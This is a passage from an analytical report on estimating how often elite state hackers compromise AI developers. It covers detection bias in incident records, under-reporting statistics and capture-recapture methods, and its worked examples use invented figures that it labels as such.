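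*Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues, 2025) analyses 108 reported attacks on satellites, ground stations and the links between them, an area in which state attackers are common. The researchers scored each attack's sophistication on two measures from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as average. Sixty of the attacks (about 55%) scored 0.5 or less on both, and they concluded that attackers use simpler chains of techniques more often. The scores are their own judgements. A typical report described only about two steps of an attack, so the researchers also had to fill in much of the detail, which produced 6,206 plausible versions of the 108 attacks.

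The larger problem is that the list includes only reported attacks. Forty-one of the 108 were jamming, which drowns out a signal and is hard for the user to miss. If subtle attacks on satellites usually go unnoticed, the list would be full of simple attacks regardless of the mix of methods attackers used. Ear and colleagues suggest that sophisticated attacks aimed directly at satellites and their links may not have been discovered yet. Their finding isn't evidence against the claim that skilled attacks go undetected, because we would expect the same finding if that claim were true.

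Closely documented single cases are better evidence of what capable states are willing to do. Ear and colleagues mention one from their group's earlier work, in which APT28, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence, broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. The researchers divide the operation into six steps, and APT28 relied on valid user accounts in all of them. So at least one major state service was willing to use simple methods against a target it cared about. We don't know how often other services do the same, and an estimate based on the known cases will be too high.

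### Who looks for state attackers, and who publishes

The argument's second premise, that fewer traces mean fewer detections, holds only if defenders search equally hard for every attacker, and they don't. Intelligence agencies search harder for foreign spies than for teenage hackers, and security companies build their reputations on finding spies. Some of this searching happens outside the victim's network, where the victim's poor logs matter less. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, an outside party other than the attacker gave the first warning 34% of the time. For ransomware the figure was only 15%, so for all other cases together it must have been above 34%. Outsiders apparently catch some of the quiet intrusions that victims miss.

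In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a contractor group whose clients had included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the group had been active since May 2018, and its targets included NASA and the Senate. The authorities took eight years to shut down its platform, though they may have known about the group for much of that time.

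The choice of which intrusions to report publicly more clearly favours those by skilled attackers. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security companies and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that the companies publish them mainly as advertising, and so choose cases with unusual techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. A researcher at one firm told them that a case needs "something unique" to be published.

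The counts fit that account. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. APT28 alone featured in 57 reports, about 9% of the total, although more than forty groups are known. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the result as a truncated sample, missing cases at the *low* end. Cheap attacks on poor victims go unreported because firms can't sell anything by writing about them.

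The public record misses cases at both ends of the skill range for different reasons, and the two effects partly offset each other when an analyst compares tiers. The earlier four-step illustration gave an OC5 intrusion a 0.4 chance of disclosure and an overall d₅ of 0.048, compared with 0.256 for OC3. If security companies eager to publish raised OC5 disclosure from 0.4 to 0.8, d₅ would double to 0.096. Even certain disclosure would raise it only to 0.12, less than half the OC3 figure.

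Security companies also aren't equally interested in all top-tier services. Of the 40 attacks on civil society that the commercial reports attributed to a state, 35 were attributed to China, Russia or Iran. Some of this concentration surely reflects who carries out such attacks, but the independent centres also found operations by Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and others that were absent from the commercial reports. North American security companies write mostly for North American customers, so a highly capable service from a friendly country might well be missing from their reports even if its operators were no better at hiding than anyone else's.

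Some of the "state-grade" cases in any dataset will be ordinary break-ins that were described as sophisticated. TalkTalk, for example, called one of its 2015 breaches a "significant and sustained" attack. Buchanan notes in the Belfer Center paper that such language makes victims look less negligent and may help with an insurance claim, and that it brings attention to security firms and journalists. The mislabeled cases inflate the known count for the upper tiers, so an analyst who accepts the labels will underestimate how many real top-tier cases are missing.

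### Campaigns with many victims

A team may hide very well at each victim and still get caught because it has so many. Suppose each victim of a campaign has a 2% chance of noticing the intruder, independently of the others, and that one discovery allows investigators to trace the rest. The chance that a campaign with n victims comes to light is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If each victim independently has a 2% chance of detecting an intrusion, and one detection exposes the whole campaign, then any given intrusion has a 2% chance of being discovered in a campaign with one victim and a 64% chance in a campaign with fifty, even if the attackers are equally skilled. Something like this happened to the Equation group. Once investigators had samples of its code, they could find it in important targets all over the world.

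The BRICKSTORM discoveries show how exposing one campaign can change the odds of detection elsewhere. After Google's investigators worked out what to look for, they published a scanning tool that companies could run on their own systems and backups. Intruders who had been nearly invisible in 2024 became much easier to find in late 2025, although their skill had not changed. A single value of d₅ for a long period therefore averages over the years before and after defenders learned what to look for.

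This is good evidence that elite services get caught when they run broad campaigns. An OC5 operation against an AI developer could have only one victim, or a handful. In that case, the famous exposures are a poor guide to its chance of detection and probably overstate it. Detection would be more likely if the team reused tools from a wider campaign or went in through a supplier with hundreds of other customers, because someone else's discovery might then expose the operation.

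### The shape of the link

As attacker skill increases from OC1 to OC5, d probably rises at first, peaks near the extortion gangs around the middle of the scale, and then falls toward espionage. Many break-ins by hobbyists never enter any dataset, because the victim doesn't investigate or nobody thinks the case worth recording, whereas extortion gangs tell their victims what they have done. The rise at the lower end has little direct bearing on the top-tier rate, but an analyst who drew a straight line through all five tiers would get the upper end wrong.

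There is decent evidence that detection falls from criminals to state spies. Oppenheimer's delays and Mandiant's dwell times come from quite different records, and both show this fall, even if they largely reflect the attackers' aims. No published figures separate OC4 from OC5, the comparison that matters most here. Mandiant's espionage category combines the two, and Oppenheimer separates only states from everyone else.

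d₅ is probably lower than d₄, because the top tier has more skill, more time and fewer victims per operation. Agencies hunt it harder and security companies are keener to write about it, but most of this extra effort helps only after somebody has found a first trace. This is a judgement about mechanisms, and a sceptic could fairly reply that a service that saves its best methods will often look like OC4 and be caught as easily.

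### AI tools in the hands of weaker attackers

AI agents that carry out much of an intrusion by themselves are now changing the lower tiers of attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. According to the NCSC, they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and their tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals.

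For now these agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. While that lasts, the gap between the tiers should widen. Weak attackers will break in more often and get caught more often, so the share of known intrusions that come from top-tier states would fall even if r₅ stayed the same. An analyst might mistake this for a decline in state activity. The extra alarms may also take up the time of people who would otherwise look for quiet intruders, which would lower d₅.

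The NCSC warned that attacks may become less noisy if future tools prioritise stealth. A criminal gang could then buy some of the concealment that used to require years of training, and its chance of detection would fall towards that of a state service. This would weaken the link between skill and detection. The record would then reflect the mix of attackers more accurately, but more intrusions would be missing from it.

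In an opinion piece, Lee raises a separate concern about who can notice attacks that use AI. A company that runs an AI model for its customers can see some of what they do with it, but Lee says the makers of Chinese models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse of their products. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled the volume of their attacks with the help of DeepSeek and other open models. In July 2026, a tool running up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts in Taiwanese government systems over four days. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used.

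Attribution will probably get harder too. The OC levels are based on headcount and budget, and agents let a few people do work that once took many. Martin notes an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the attack tool that currently gets the most attention. If a gang and a state team run the same software against the same company, they will leave much the same traces, and an investigator will have little evidence of which OC level the intrusion belongs to.

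## How far the missing intrusions distort the top-tier rate

If detection falls as skill rises, the size of the resulting error can be calculated. Suppose that over 200 firm-years there are 60 successful intrusions by criminals, 20 by ordinary state teams and 20 by top-tier state attackers. The chance that an intrusion becomes known is 0.8 for criminals, 0.4 for ordinary state teams and 0.05 for the top tier. These numbers are invented, and only evidence from outside the incident record could show whether the detection probabilities are realistic.

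| Attacker | True intrusions | Detection probability | Known intrusions | True rate per firm-year | Rate from known intrusions | Rate after dividing by the average (0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary state | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Top-tier state | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| All | 100 | 0.57 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.285 | 0.50 |

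An analyst who assumes the 57 known cases are representative will conclude that the top tier carries out under 2% of intrusions, when its true share is 20%. A tier with true share s and detection probability d makes up s × d / D of the known cases, where D is the average detection probability over all intrusions. For the top tier, that is 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.57, or 0.018.

The top-tier rate appears to be 0.005 intrusions per firm-year, or one per firm every 200 years, when the true rate is 0.10, or one every 10 years. The raw record understates each tier's rate by a factor of 1/d, where d is the fraction of that tier's intrusions that are detected. This factor is 20 for the top tier and 1.25 for criminals.

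A more careful analyst might have learned from a survey, say, that 57% of all intrusions become known, and divided every count by 0.57. The estimated top-tier rate is then r × d / D, which is still too low by a factor of D/d, or 11.4. The error is easy to overlook because the corrected total of 100 intrusions is right. But the correction assigns most of the missing cases to criminals, whose intrusions were already the best recorded. It credits them with 84 intrusions instead of 60, and the top tier with fewer than two instead of 20.

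### Luck, small errors and false trends

Even an analyst who knew the exact detection probability would have a very uncertain estimate of the top-tier rate. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model for under-reported counts. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent events that occur at a steady average rate) with mean λ. Each event has a probability p of being reported, so the reported count is also Poisson, with mean λp. For the top tier, λ is 20 and p is d₅ = 0.05, so the mean reported count is 1. There is then a 37% chance of no known intrusions, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The analyst would multiply the known count by 20 to correct for detection, and so would estimate 0, 20, or at least 40 intrusions.

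Small errors in d₅ also change the estimate a lot. With one known case, a d₅ of 0.03 implies 33 intrusions and a d₅ of 0.07 implies 14. The same error of two percentage points in the criminals' detection probability would change the estimate of 60 criminal intrusions by less than two.

Multiplication also makes the yearly counts look more erratic than they were. If the one known intrusion happened in the third year of five, the corrected series is 0, 0, 20, 0, 0, which looks like a sudden offensive. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) reports a related problem in simulated disease counts. Dividing the counts by the correct reporting probability before fitting a model removed the bias from only one of the model's parameters.

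Changes in detection can also look like changes in attacks. If d₅ rose from 0.05 to 0.10, known top-tier intrusions would double even if the true rate stayed the same. Something similar seems to have happened with zero-days. Project Zero, a Google team that studies them, keeps a public list of those that attackers are known to have used. The list grew by 25 in 2020 and by 58 in 2021, and *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) attributes the jump mainly to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 were flaws in Apple and Android products that anonymous researchers had reported. The public probably learned that attackers were using them only because Apple and Google's Android team had just begun to say so in their security bulletins. That change accounts for over a third of the increase.

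### When there are no known intrusions

A single developer's record may well contain no known top-tier intrusions. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

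The version for intrusions needs one more term. With a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no known intrusions in N firm-years is

e^(−N × r × d).

The 95% limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, which happens when N × r × d is about 3. The limit is therefore about 3 / (N × d). Suppose ten firms have gone five years, or 50 firm-years, without a known top-tier intrusion. If detection is certain, the limit is 0.06 per firm-year, or one intrusion per firm every 17 years. If d₅ is 0.05, the limit is 1.2 per firm-year. At that rate the ten firms would have suffered about 60 top-tier intrusions, and there would still be a 5% chance that none of them became known.

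Surgeons can often leave d out of the formula because they generally find out eventually if they have cut a bile duct. But some side effects of medicines are easy to miss, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was (d), and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long (N).

A longer record can make up for poor detection, but only slowly. To bring the limit back down to 0.06 with a d₅ of 0.05, the analyst would need 1,000 firm-years without a known intrusion, such as twenty firms over fifty years. *Detecting target species* derives the same relationship for biologists searching for a rare animal, who need a number of samples proportional to 1/d.

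The figure of 1.2 is a limit, and using it as a cautious estimate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper 95% limits chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. A rate of 1.2 would mean a 97% chance of at least one top-tier intrusion within three years. A board that believed this might conclude that a foreign service already has the weights and that paying to protect them has little point.

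### What a clean search is worth

A developer that has found no intruder will want to know how likely it is that one got in. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020) faced the same question in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, which looked for a fungus that was killing salamanders in Europe. They took 11,189 samples from wild amphibians at 594 sites, nearly all in the United States, and did not find it. They point out that the chance of missing the fungus where it is present differs from the chance that it is present where nobody found it. They calculated the second from the first using Bayes' rule, which also requires an estimate of how likely the fungus was to be there before the survey.

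For a company, let p be the chance of a top-tier compromise before taking the clean record into account. If there are no false alarms, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 10% and d is 0.8, the chance of a compromise falls to about 2%, which is reassuring. If d is 0.05, it falls only to about 9.5%, because the odds of a compromise are multiplied by 1 − d and so drop by just a twentieth.

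The biologists could make up for weak individual tests by testing many animals. They assumed that a swab would detect the fungus on 75% of infected animals, and that as few as 10% of the animals at an infected site might carry it. Testing one animal would then reveal the fungus only 7.5% of the time, not much better than the invented d₅, but testing thirty would reveal it about 90% of the time. A company can't do the same by running one scan thirty times, because a scanner that fails to recognise malware the first time will miss it again. The company would need search methods that fail for different reasons. Even the biologists could not rule out a fungus that was widespread but infected very few animals at each site.

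The same calculation also gives the detection probability needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses it to work out how hard conservation managers must search before they declare an island free of rats. Managers who are 90% sure that the rats are gone need a search with a 53% chance of finding any survivors to become 95% sure, and a 91% chance to become 99% sure. A developer that starts with a 10% chance of compromise needs the same detection probabilities. With a d₅ of 0.05, finding nothing raises its confidence that it has not been compromised only from 90% to 90.5%.

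Ramsey and colleagues also imagine two islands where equally thorough searches find no rats, but one island had large gaps in its poison bait. Managers should be less confident that the rats are gone from that island. Likewise, a developer with valuable weights and weak security might reasonably start with a 50% chance of compromise. If d₅ is 0.05, a clean record lowers this only to 49%. The two developers have the same record but should reach very different conclusions, because those conclusions depend almost entirely on what they believed before they looked.

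Some security metrics don't account for undetected intrusions. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes one called time to first compromise, which measures how long a computer runs before its first malware alarm, so a company could improve its score by turning the alarm off.

### The careless part of the top tier

So far, every top-tier intrusion in the example has had the same 5% chance of becoming known. In practice the chance must vary between operations, because even elite services often use ordinary methods. Intruders also vary in how careful they are. Buchanan's article for The Cipher Brief distinguishes those who write custom code for each target from those who are sloppier or in a hurry.

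Suppose 4 of the 20 top-tier intrusions are careless, each with a 0.2 chance of becoming known, and the other 16 are careful, each with a 0.0125 chance. The expected number of known cases is 4 × 0.2 + 16 × 0.0125 = 1, as before. But careless intrusions make up 80% of the expected known cases and only 20% of all the intrusions.

This also makes an obvious correction to the rate come out too low. An analyst might estimate how likely each known top-tier case was to come to light, then divide the observed rate by the average. That average would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0125, or about 0.16, because most of the known cases were easy to discover. Dividing by it gives six intrusions instead of twenty.

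The same selection distorts what defenders learn about attackers' methods. Of the 58 zero-days on Project Zero's list for 2021, 39 exploited errors in how programs handle memory, a type of flaw attackers have used for decades. Only two of the 58 struck Stone as novel. Attackers may have had no need for anything new, or defenders may be finding only the kinds of attack they already know how to find. Stone expected a few more surprises, though she thinks public research supports the idea that familiar methods still work most of the time. Even so, the list is weak evidence about the methods an OC5 team would save for its most important target.

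The same bias distorts comparisons between targets. In the 2019 data, Microsoft products appeared to attract about five times as many zero-day attacks as Apple's or Google's. Stone (2020) thought better detection was the more likely explanation, since Microsoft lets outside security companies run detection tools on its systems and people have been building such tools for Windows the longest. As of early 2022, Project Zero knew of no zero-day that attackers had used against cloud systems. Such attacks may have gone undetected, so this gives little reassurance to an AI developer that keeps its weights on cloud servers.

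It is also hard to tell from known cases which defences work. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Fewer than 10% were in web browsers, a historic low. They credit stronger browsers but also think attackers have become better at hiding. They counted another 14 in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances at the boundary of a company's network, but think this figure is probably too low because most of these devices can't run intruder-detection software. If a developer tripled its d₅ from 0.05 to 0.15 while its true intrusion rate stayed the same, it would have three times as many known top-tier intrusions and look worse defended.

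The few careful teams that do get caught offer limited evidence about the rest. The best-documented is probably the team behind Project Sauron, which Kaspersky discovered in September 2015 after noticing odd traffic on a client's network. According to Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron*, the team had apparently studied what exposed earlier groups, such as Equation, and avoided repeating it. It built nearly all its main tools separately for each victim and never used the same servers against two of them. This made the discovery of one victim less likely to expose the whole campaign, though similarities in the code still gave Kaspersky something to search for. Kaspersky found more than 30 victims and believed that there were many more. It never found out how the attackers first got in, which is what the next target would most want to know. If the best teams study one another's failures, they are least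 likely to repeat the mistakes found in published cases.

### Wrong labels

Attribution mistakes can raise or lower the estimated top-tier rate. In the example so far, every known case has been labeled correctly. Suppose instead that investigators label half of the known top-tier cases as lower-tier, and a small share of the other 56 known cases as top-tier.

| Lower-tier cases wrongly labelled top-tier | Expected cases labelled top-tier | Rate from labelled cases | Rate after dividing by d₅ = 0.05 |
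|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.017 | 0.33 |

The true rate is 0.10. With 2% of the other cases wrongly promoted to the top tier, more than two-thirds of the cases placed there are false. Health officials have the same problem when they test for a disease that has nearly disappeared, because most positive results are then false even if the test is good. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* therefore adds the expected false positives to the true ones when it sets the number of positive tests officials can accept.

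Wrong labels distort the uncorrected rate less than missed intrusions do. Investigators would have to mislabel about 35% of lower-tier cases as top-tier before that rate reached 0.10. Wrong labels matter far more after the correction for low detection, because dividing by 0.05 counts each mislabeled case as twenty top-tier intrusions. An analyst who makes this correction without checking the labels can easily end up with a rate that is too high.

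Errors are likely in both directions. Investigators used to treat a zero-day as a sign of a leading state service, but that sign is no longer reliable. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, and another nine to financially motivated groups. Anyone who still classifies cases this way will wrongly place some criminals in the top tier.

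Treating long concealment as one sign of skill has the opposite effect. Kaspersky lists "successfully stolen information for many years before being discovered" among the features of the top groups. By that standard, a top-tier operation that a company catches in its first week looks like the work of a less capable group, so careless top-tier operations will tend to end up in a lower tier.

Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. Virus Bulletin's *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) noted that analysts often mentioned this possibility but had published little evidence of it. Kaspersky called attribution "an unsolvable problem" for the most advanced attackers, whose apparent mistakes may be deliberate. But estimating intrusion rates requires only the attackers' tier, which is easier to determine than their identity. For example, Kaspersky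 was confident that a state was behind Project Sauron, although it would not say which one.

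## Why known intrusions alone cannot reveal how many were missed

An analyst who doesn't know d₅ can't estimate it from counts of known intrusions sorted by tier, even with many intrusions and a good model. The distribution of a Poisson count depends only on its mean, here N × r₅ × d₅, so every pair of values for r₅ and d₅ with the same product fits the counts equally well. More firm-years would make the estimate of the product more precise, but even unlimited data of this kind would not separate the two factors, which means that r₅ is not *identifiable* from these counts. Adding the other tiers doesn't help, because five tiers give five products for ten unknowns.

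Standard software may return an estimate anyway. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, plot the likelihood for a population of unknown size in which 100 individuals have been observed. It forms a long ridge along the pairs of population size and detection probability whose product is about 100. The ridge is highest at a population of 100 with certain detection, because a count of 100 is then guaranteed. Applied to intrusions, this estimate would mean that none had been missed.

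### Two lists and their overlap

Several organisations keep lists of intrusions, and some intrusions appear on more than one list. Biologists use similar overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations, in a method called capture-recapture. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose an incident-response firm knows of 40 state intrusions, a government agency knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The firm found 12 of the agency's 30 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the intrusions, its 40 cases imply 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different intrusions, so 42 are on neither. The general formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

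40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) describe the formula's conditions in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*. The population must not change between the two counts. Every individual must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. Analysts must also match the records without error. Using a method that relaxes some of these conditions, they estimated from three lists of victims that the conflict in Gaza caused 59,441 deaths between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, about 26% more than the official figure.

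Lists of intrusions break all these conditions to some degree. If the agency warns the firm about 8 cases that the firm would have missed, the firm's list grows to 48, the overlap grows to 20, and the estimate falls to 72. When a victim discovers and evicts an intruder, a later search has less to find, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Matching is also difficult because security companies use different names for the same hackers and often withhold the victim's name. If analysts fail to match 4 of the 12 shared cases, the estimate rises to 150.

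An analyst with good access to both organisations could correct some of these errors by asking who told whom what, but unequal chances of detection are much harder to correct.

### When some intrusions are harder to find

If 80 of 100 intrusions each have a 50% chance of appearing on each of two independent lists, and the other 20 have a 5% chance, each list should contain about 41 cases, with about 20 on both. The estimated total is then 41 × 41 / 20, or about 84. The two lists together contain 62 different cases, so the analyst infers that 22 are missing when the true number is 38. The estimate is too low because almost all the cases on both lists come from the 80 that are easier to detect, so the analyst has in effect estimated the size of that group alone.

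The standard remedy is to split the population into groups with similar chances of detection and estimate each separately. For the 20 hard intrusions, each list is expected to contain one case, and the expected overlap is 0.05 cases. The formula divides by the overlap, which is zero about 95% of the time, so it usually gives no estimate for this group.

Repeated searches seem to offer a better way to estimate how many intrusions were missed. An intrusion found in five out of six searches was presumably easier to detect than one found only once. From the numbers found once, twice and so on, an analyst might estimate the distribution of detection probabilities, and then use it to estimate how many intrusions were never found.

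The same set of known intrusions can be consistent with very different numbers of missed ones. Suppose two independent searches find 100 intrusions between them, 67 in only one search and 33 in both. If each search had a 50% chance of finding any given intrusion, a quarter of all intrusions would be found twice, half once and a quarter never, so the searches would have missed about 33. If instead each search had a 10% chance of finding any one of the hardest 60% of intrusions and a 60% chance of finding any one of the rest, 15% would be found twice, 30% once and 55% never. One-third of the known cases would still have been found twice, but the searches would have missed about 122.

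### Identical data, different numbers missing

More searches and more cases don't solve the problem. William Link, a statistician at the US Geological Survey, showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models can predict nearly the same observations from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives compact examples. Of the animals detected at least once, the table shows the percentage detected each number of times.

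| Assumed distribution of detection probabilities | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times | Unseen per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: uniform | 23.1 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 22 |
| Example 1: three groups | 23.1 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 15 |
| Example 2: logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | – | 83 |
| Example 2: beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | – | 156 |

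In example 1, biologists trap animals on six occasions. In the first population, an animal's chance of being caught each time varies evenly from about 0.01 to 0.76. The second population has three groups: 35% of the animals have a chance of 0.16, 41% have 0.45 and 24% have 0.69. Both populations produce exactly the same distribution of capture data, but the first has 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught, while the second has 15.

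Another statistician, Huggins, had suggested that the difficulty might disappear if no animal were almost impossible to detect. Link built example 1 to meet that condition. In both populations, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being detected during the six occasions, but the data still don't determine how many animals were missed.

Example 2 has five occasions and compares two standard families of curves. The logit-normal is a bell curve for the log-odds of detection, and the beta is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The two would produce such similar data that only an enormous sample could tell them apart, yet they predict 83 and 156 unseen animals per 100 seen. The gap is much wider than in example 1, presumably because both populations contain many animals that are very rarely detected. This makes example 2 the better guide to skilled intruders.

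If an animal has detection probability p, its chance of turning up exactly x times in T searches is a polynomial in p with no power higher than T. The average of that chance over the whole population therefore depends only on the first T moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p to the power T. An analyst who knew all T moments could calculate the share of animals that never turned up. But the data include only the animals that did turn up, so the analyst learns only what proportion of those were found once, twice, and so on. If every moment shrinks by the same factor, these proportions stay the same while the unseen share grows.

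In the example with two searches, the average of p is 0.5 and the average of p² is 0.25 when every intrusion has a 50% chance of being found by each search. With the mixture of hard and easy intrusions, the averages are 0.30 and 0.15. Both are 60% of their values in the first case, so the known cases look the same.

Link also constructed an oddly wavy curve whose first nine moments are each 14/15 of those of a uniform distribution. After nine searches, the data would fit a uniform distribution perfectly, and the analyst would predict 11 unseen animals per 100 seen when the true figure was 19. To anyone who objected that nobody would think of fitting such a curve, Link replied, "That's exactly my point!" Such a curve might occur in nature, and the analyst could not tell from the data.

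Detection probabilities may well follow a stranger distribution among intruders than among animals, because intruders can study how others were caught. The Project Sauron team, for example, seems to have studied the exposure of earlier groups. The detection probabilities of careful teams might therefore cluster near zero. That part of the distribution has the most effect on the number missed, and the data contain the least information about it.

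### Even with the detection probability of every known case

Even if an analyst knew the exact detection probability of each known intrusion, the total would still be hard to estimate. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) explains why. Intrusions enter the sample in proportion to their detectability, so a known intrusion that had a 1% chance of detection has to stand for 100 intrusions, and one that had a 50% chance for two. Adding up 1/p over the known intrusions, where p is each one's detection probability, gives the right total on average, but an individual estimate can be very far off.

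Consider again the 20 top-tier intrusions of which 4 are careless, with a detection probability of 0.2, and 16 are careful, with a detection probability of 0.0125. Each known careless case counts as 5 and each known careful case as 80. There is an 82% chance that no careful case is known, and the estimate then leaves out the careful ones altogether. If one does become known, the estimate jumps by 80. Johndrow and colleagues show that the mean squared error is

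N × (average of 1/p − 1),

where the average runs over all N cases, known and unknown. Here it comes to 20 × (65 − 1) = 1,280, so the typical error is about 36 on a true total of 20.

If many intrusions have a detection probability p close to 0, the average of 1/p can be infinite, and so can the expected squared error. This happens even when detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In practice, analysts do worse because they also have to estimate each p.

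Johndrow and colleagues therefore propose estimating only the number of cases whose detection probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In simulated populations of 2,000 individuals with four lists, their method had a typical error of 797 for the whole population, but between 121 and 211 for the part above thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25. They also tried three models that assume a particular shape for the distribution of detection probabilities. When the assumed shape was wrong, the models' 95% intervals contained the true total in at most 70% of simulations, and usually in none.

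They then examined a well-known data set on 68 snowshoe hares caught over six trapping occasions. Models that fitted these data about equally well had given totals from 76 to 92, and the interval around the estimate of 92 reached 153. Estimates restricted to the more detectable hares were all around 80, with much less uncertainty.

A threshold would be acceptable for criminal intrusions, most of which are fairly easy to detect, but for the top tier it removes the cases of most interest. Johndrow and colleagues suggest setting the threshold high enough that any sizeable group above it is likely to show up in the data. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case from a group that makes up a fifth of 100 intrusions, the threshold has to be a detection probability of about 0.15. That keeps the 4 careless top-tier intrusions and drops the 16 careful ones. A larger sample would allow a lower threshold,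 but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, too few for a sample of thousands of intrusions.

### What the replies to Link rescue

Several statisticians thought that Link had overstated the problem. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, proved that the population size can be identified if the analyst assumes a suitable family of distributions for the detection probabilities. If they follow a beta distribution, three searches are enough. If the population consists of m groups, each with its own detection probability, the analyst needs 2m searches. An analyst who believed that each of the five OC levels had a fixed detection probability would therefore need ten independent searches covering the same intrusions.

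In a response printed with the paper, Link accepted the mathematics but found it "not very reassuring". In his example, four searches find animals once, twice, three times and four times in the proportions 28:18:12:7. Either a population with two groups or one with beta-distributed detection probabilities can produce these proportions. Under the first model the searches have found 76% of the animals, and under the second only 51%, so the second population is 50% larger. Population size is identifiable within each family of models, but the data give no reason to prefer one family to the other.

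Holzmann and colleagues had also suggested that analysts who didn't want to assume a family might do better with methods that don't require one. Link looked at the most popular of these, the jackknife. With many searches, it amounts to drawing a polynomial curve through the numbers of animals seen once, twice and so on, then reading off its value at zero. Using the jackknife therefore still means assuming a curve, and this assumption is harder to defend because few analysts know they are making it.

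Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, objected that Link's analysis used the proportions among the animals seen but ignored how many animals there were in all. They showed that including this number makes the model formally identifiable, and concluded that valid estimates of the population size were possible after all.

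They retreated from that conclusion in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012). Formal identifiability means only that different populations produce different distributions of data. There is only one total to observe, and the estimate need not approach the truth even in a very large population. They illustrated this with Link's four-search example, in which a beta population of 384 and a two-group population of 256 both yield 195 known animals on average. Their method picked the right population in 76% of simulations when the two-group population was the true one, but in only 41% when the beta population was. Link pointed out to them that if the population size is unknown, the method favours the two-group model whatever the data, because that model implies better detection.

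Their estimates instead approach the smallest population that fits the data. This minimum is useful, and Mao (2008) had already argued for estimating it in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. Mao accepted that the data place no upper limit on the number of missing cases, but thought Link was too pessimistic in saying that the data reveal essentially nothing about that number. An analyst can estimate a lower limit without knowing the shape of the distribution.

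The approach goes back to Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*. In the version that Mao gives, the number of unseen cases is at least

(T − 1) × f₁² / (2T × f₂),

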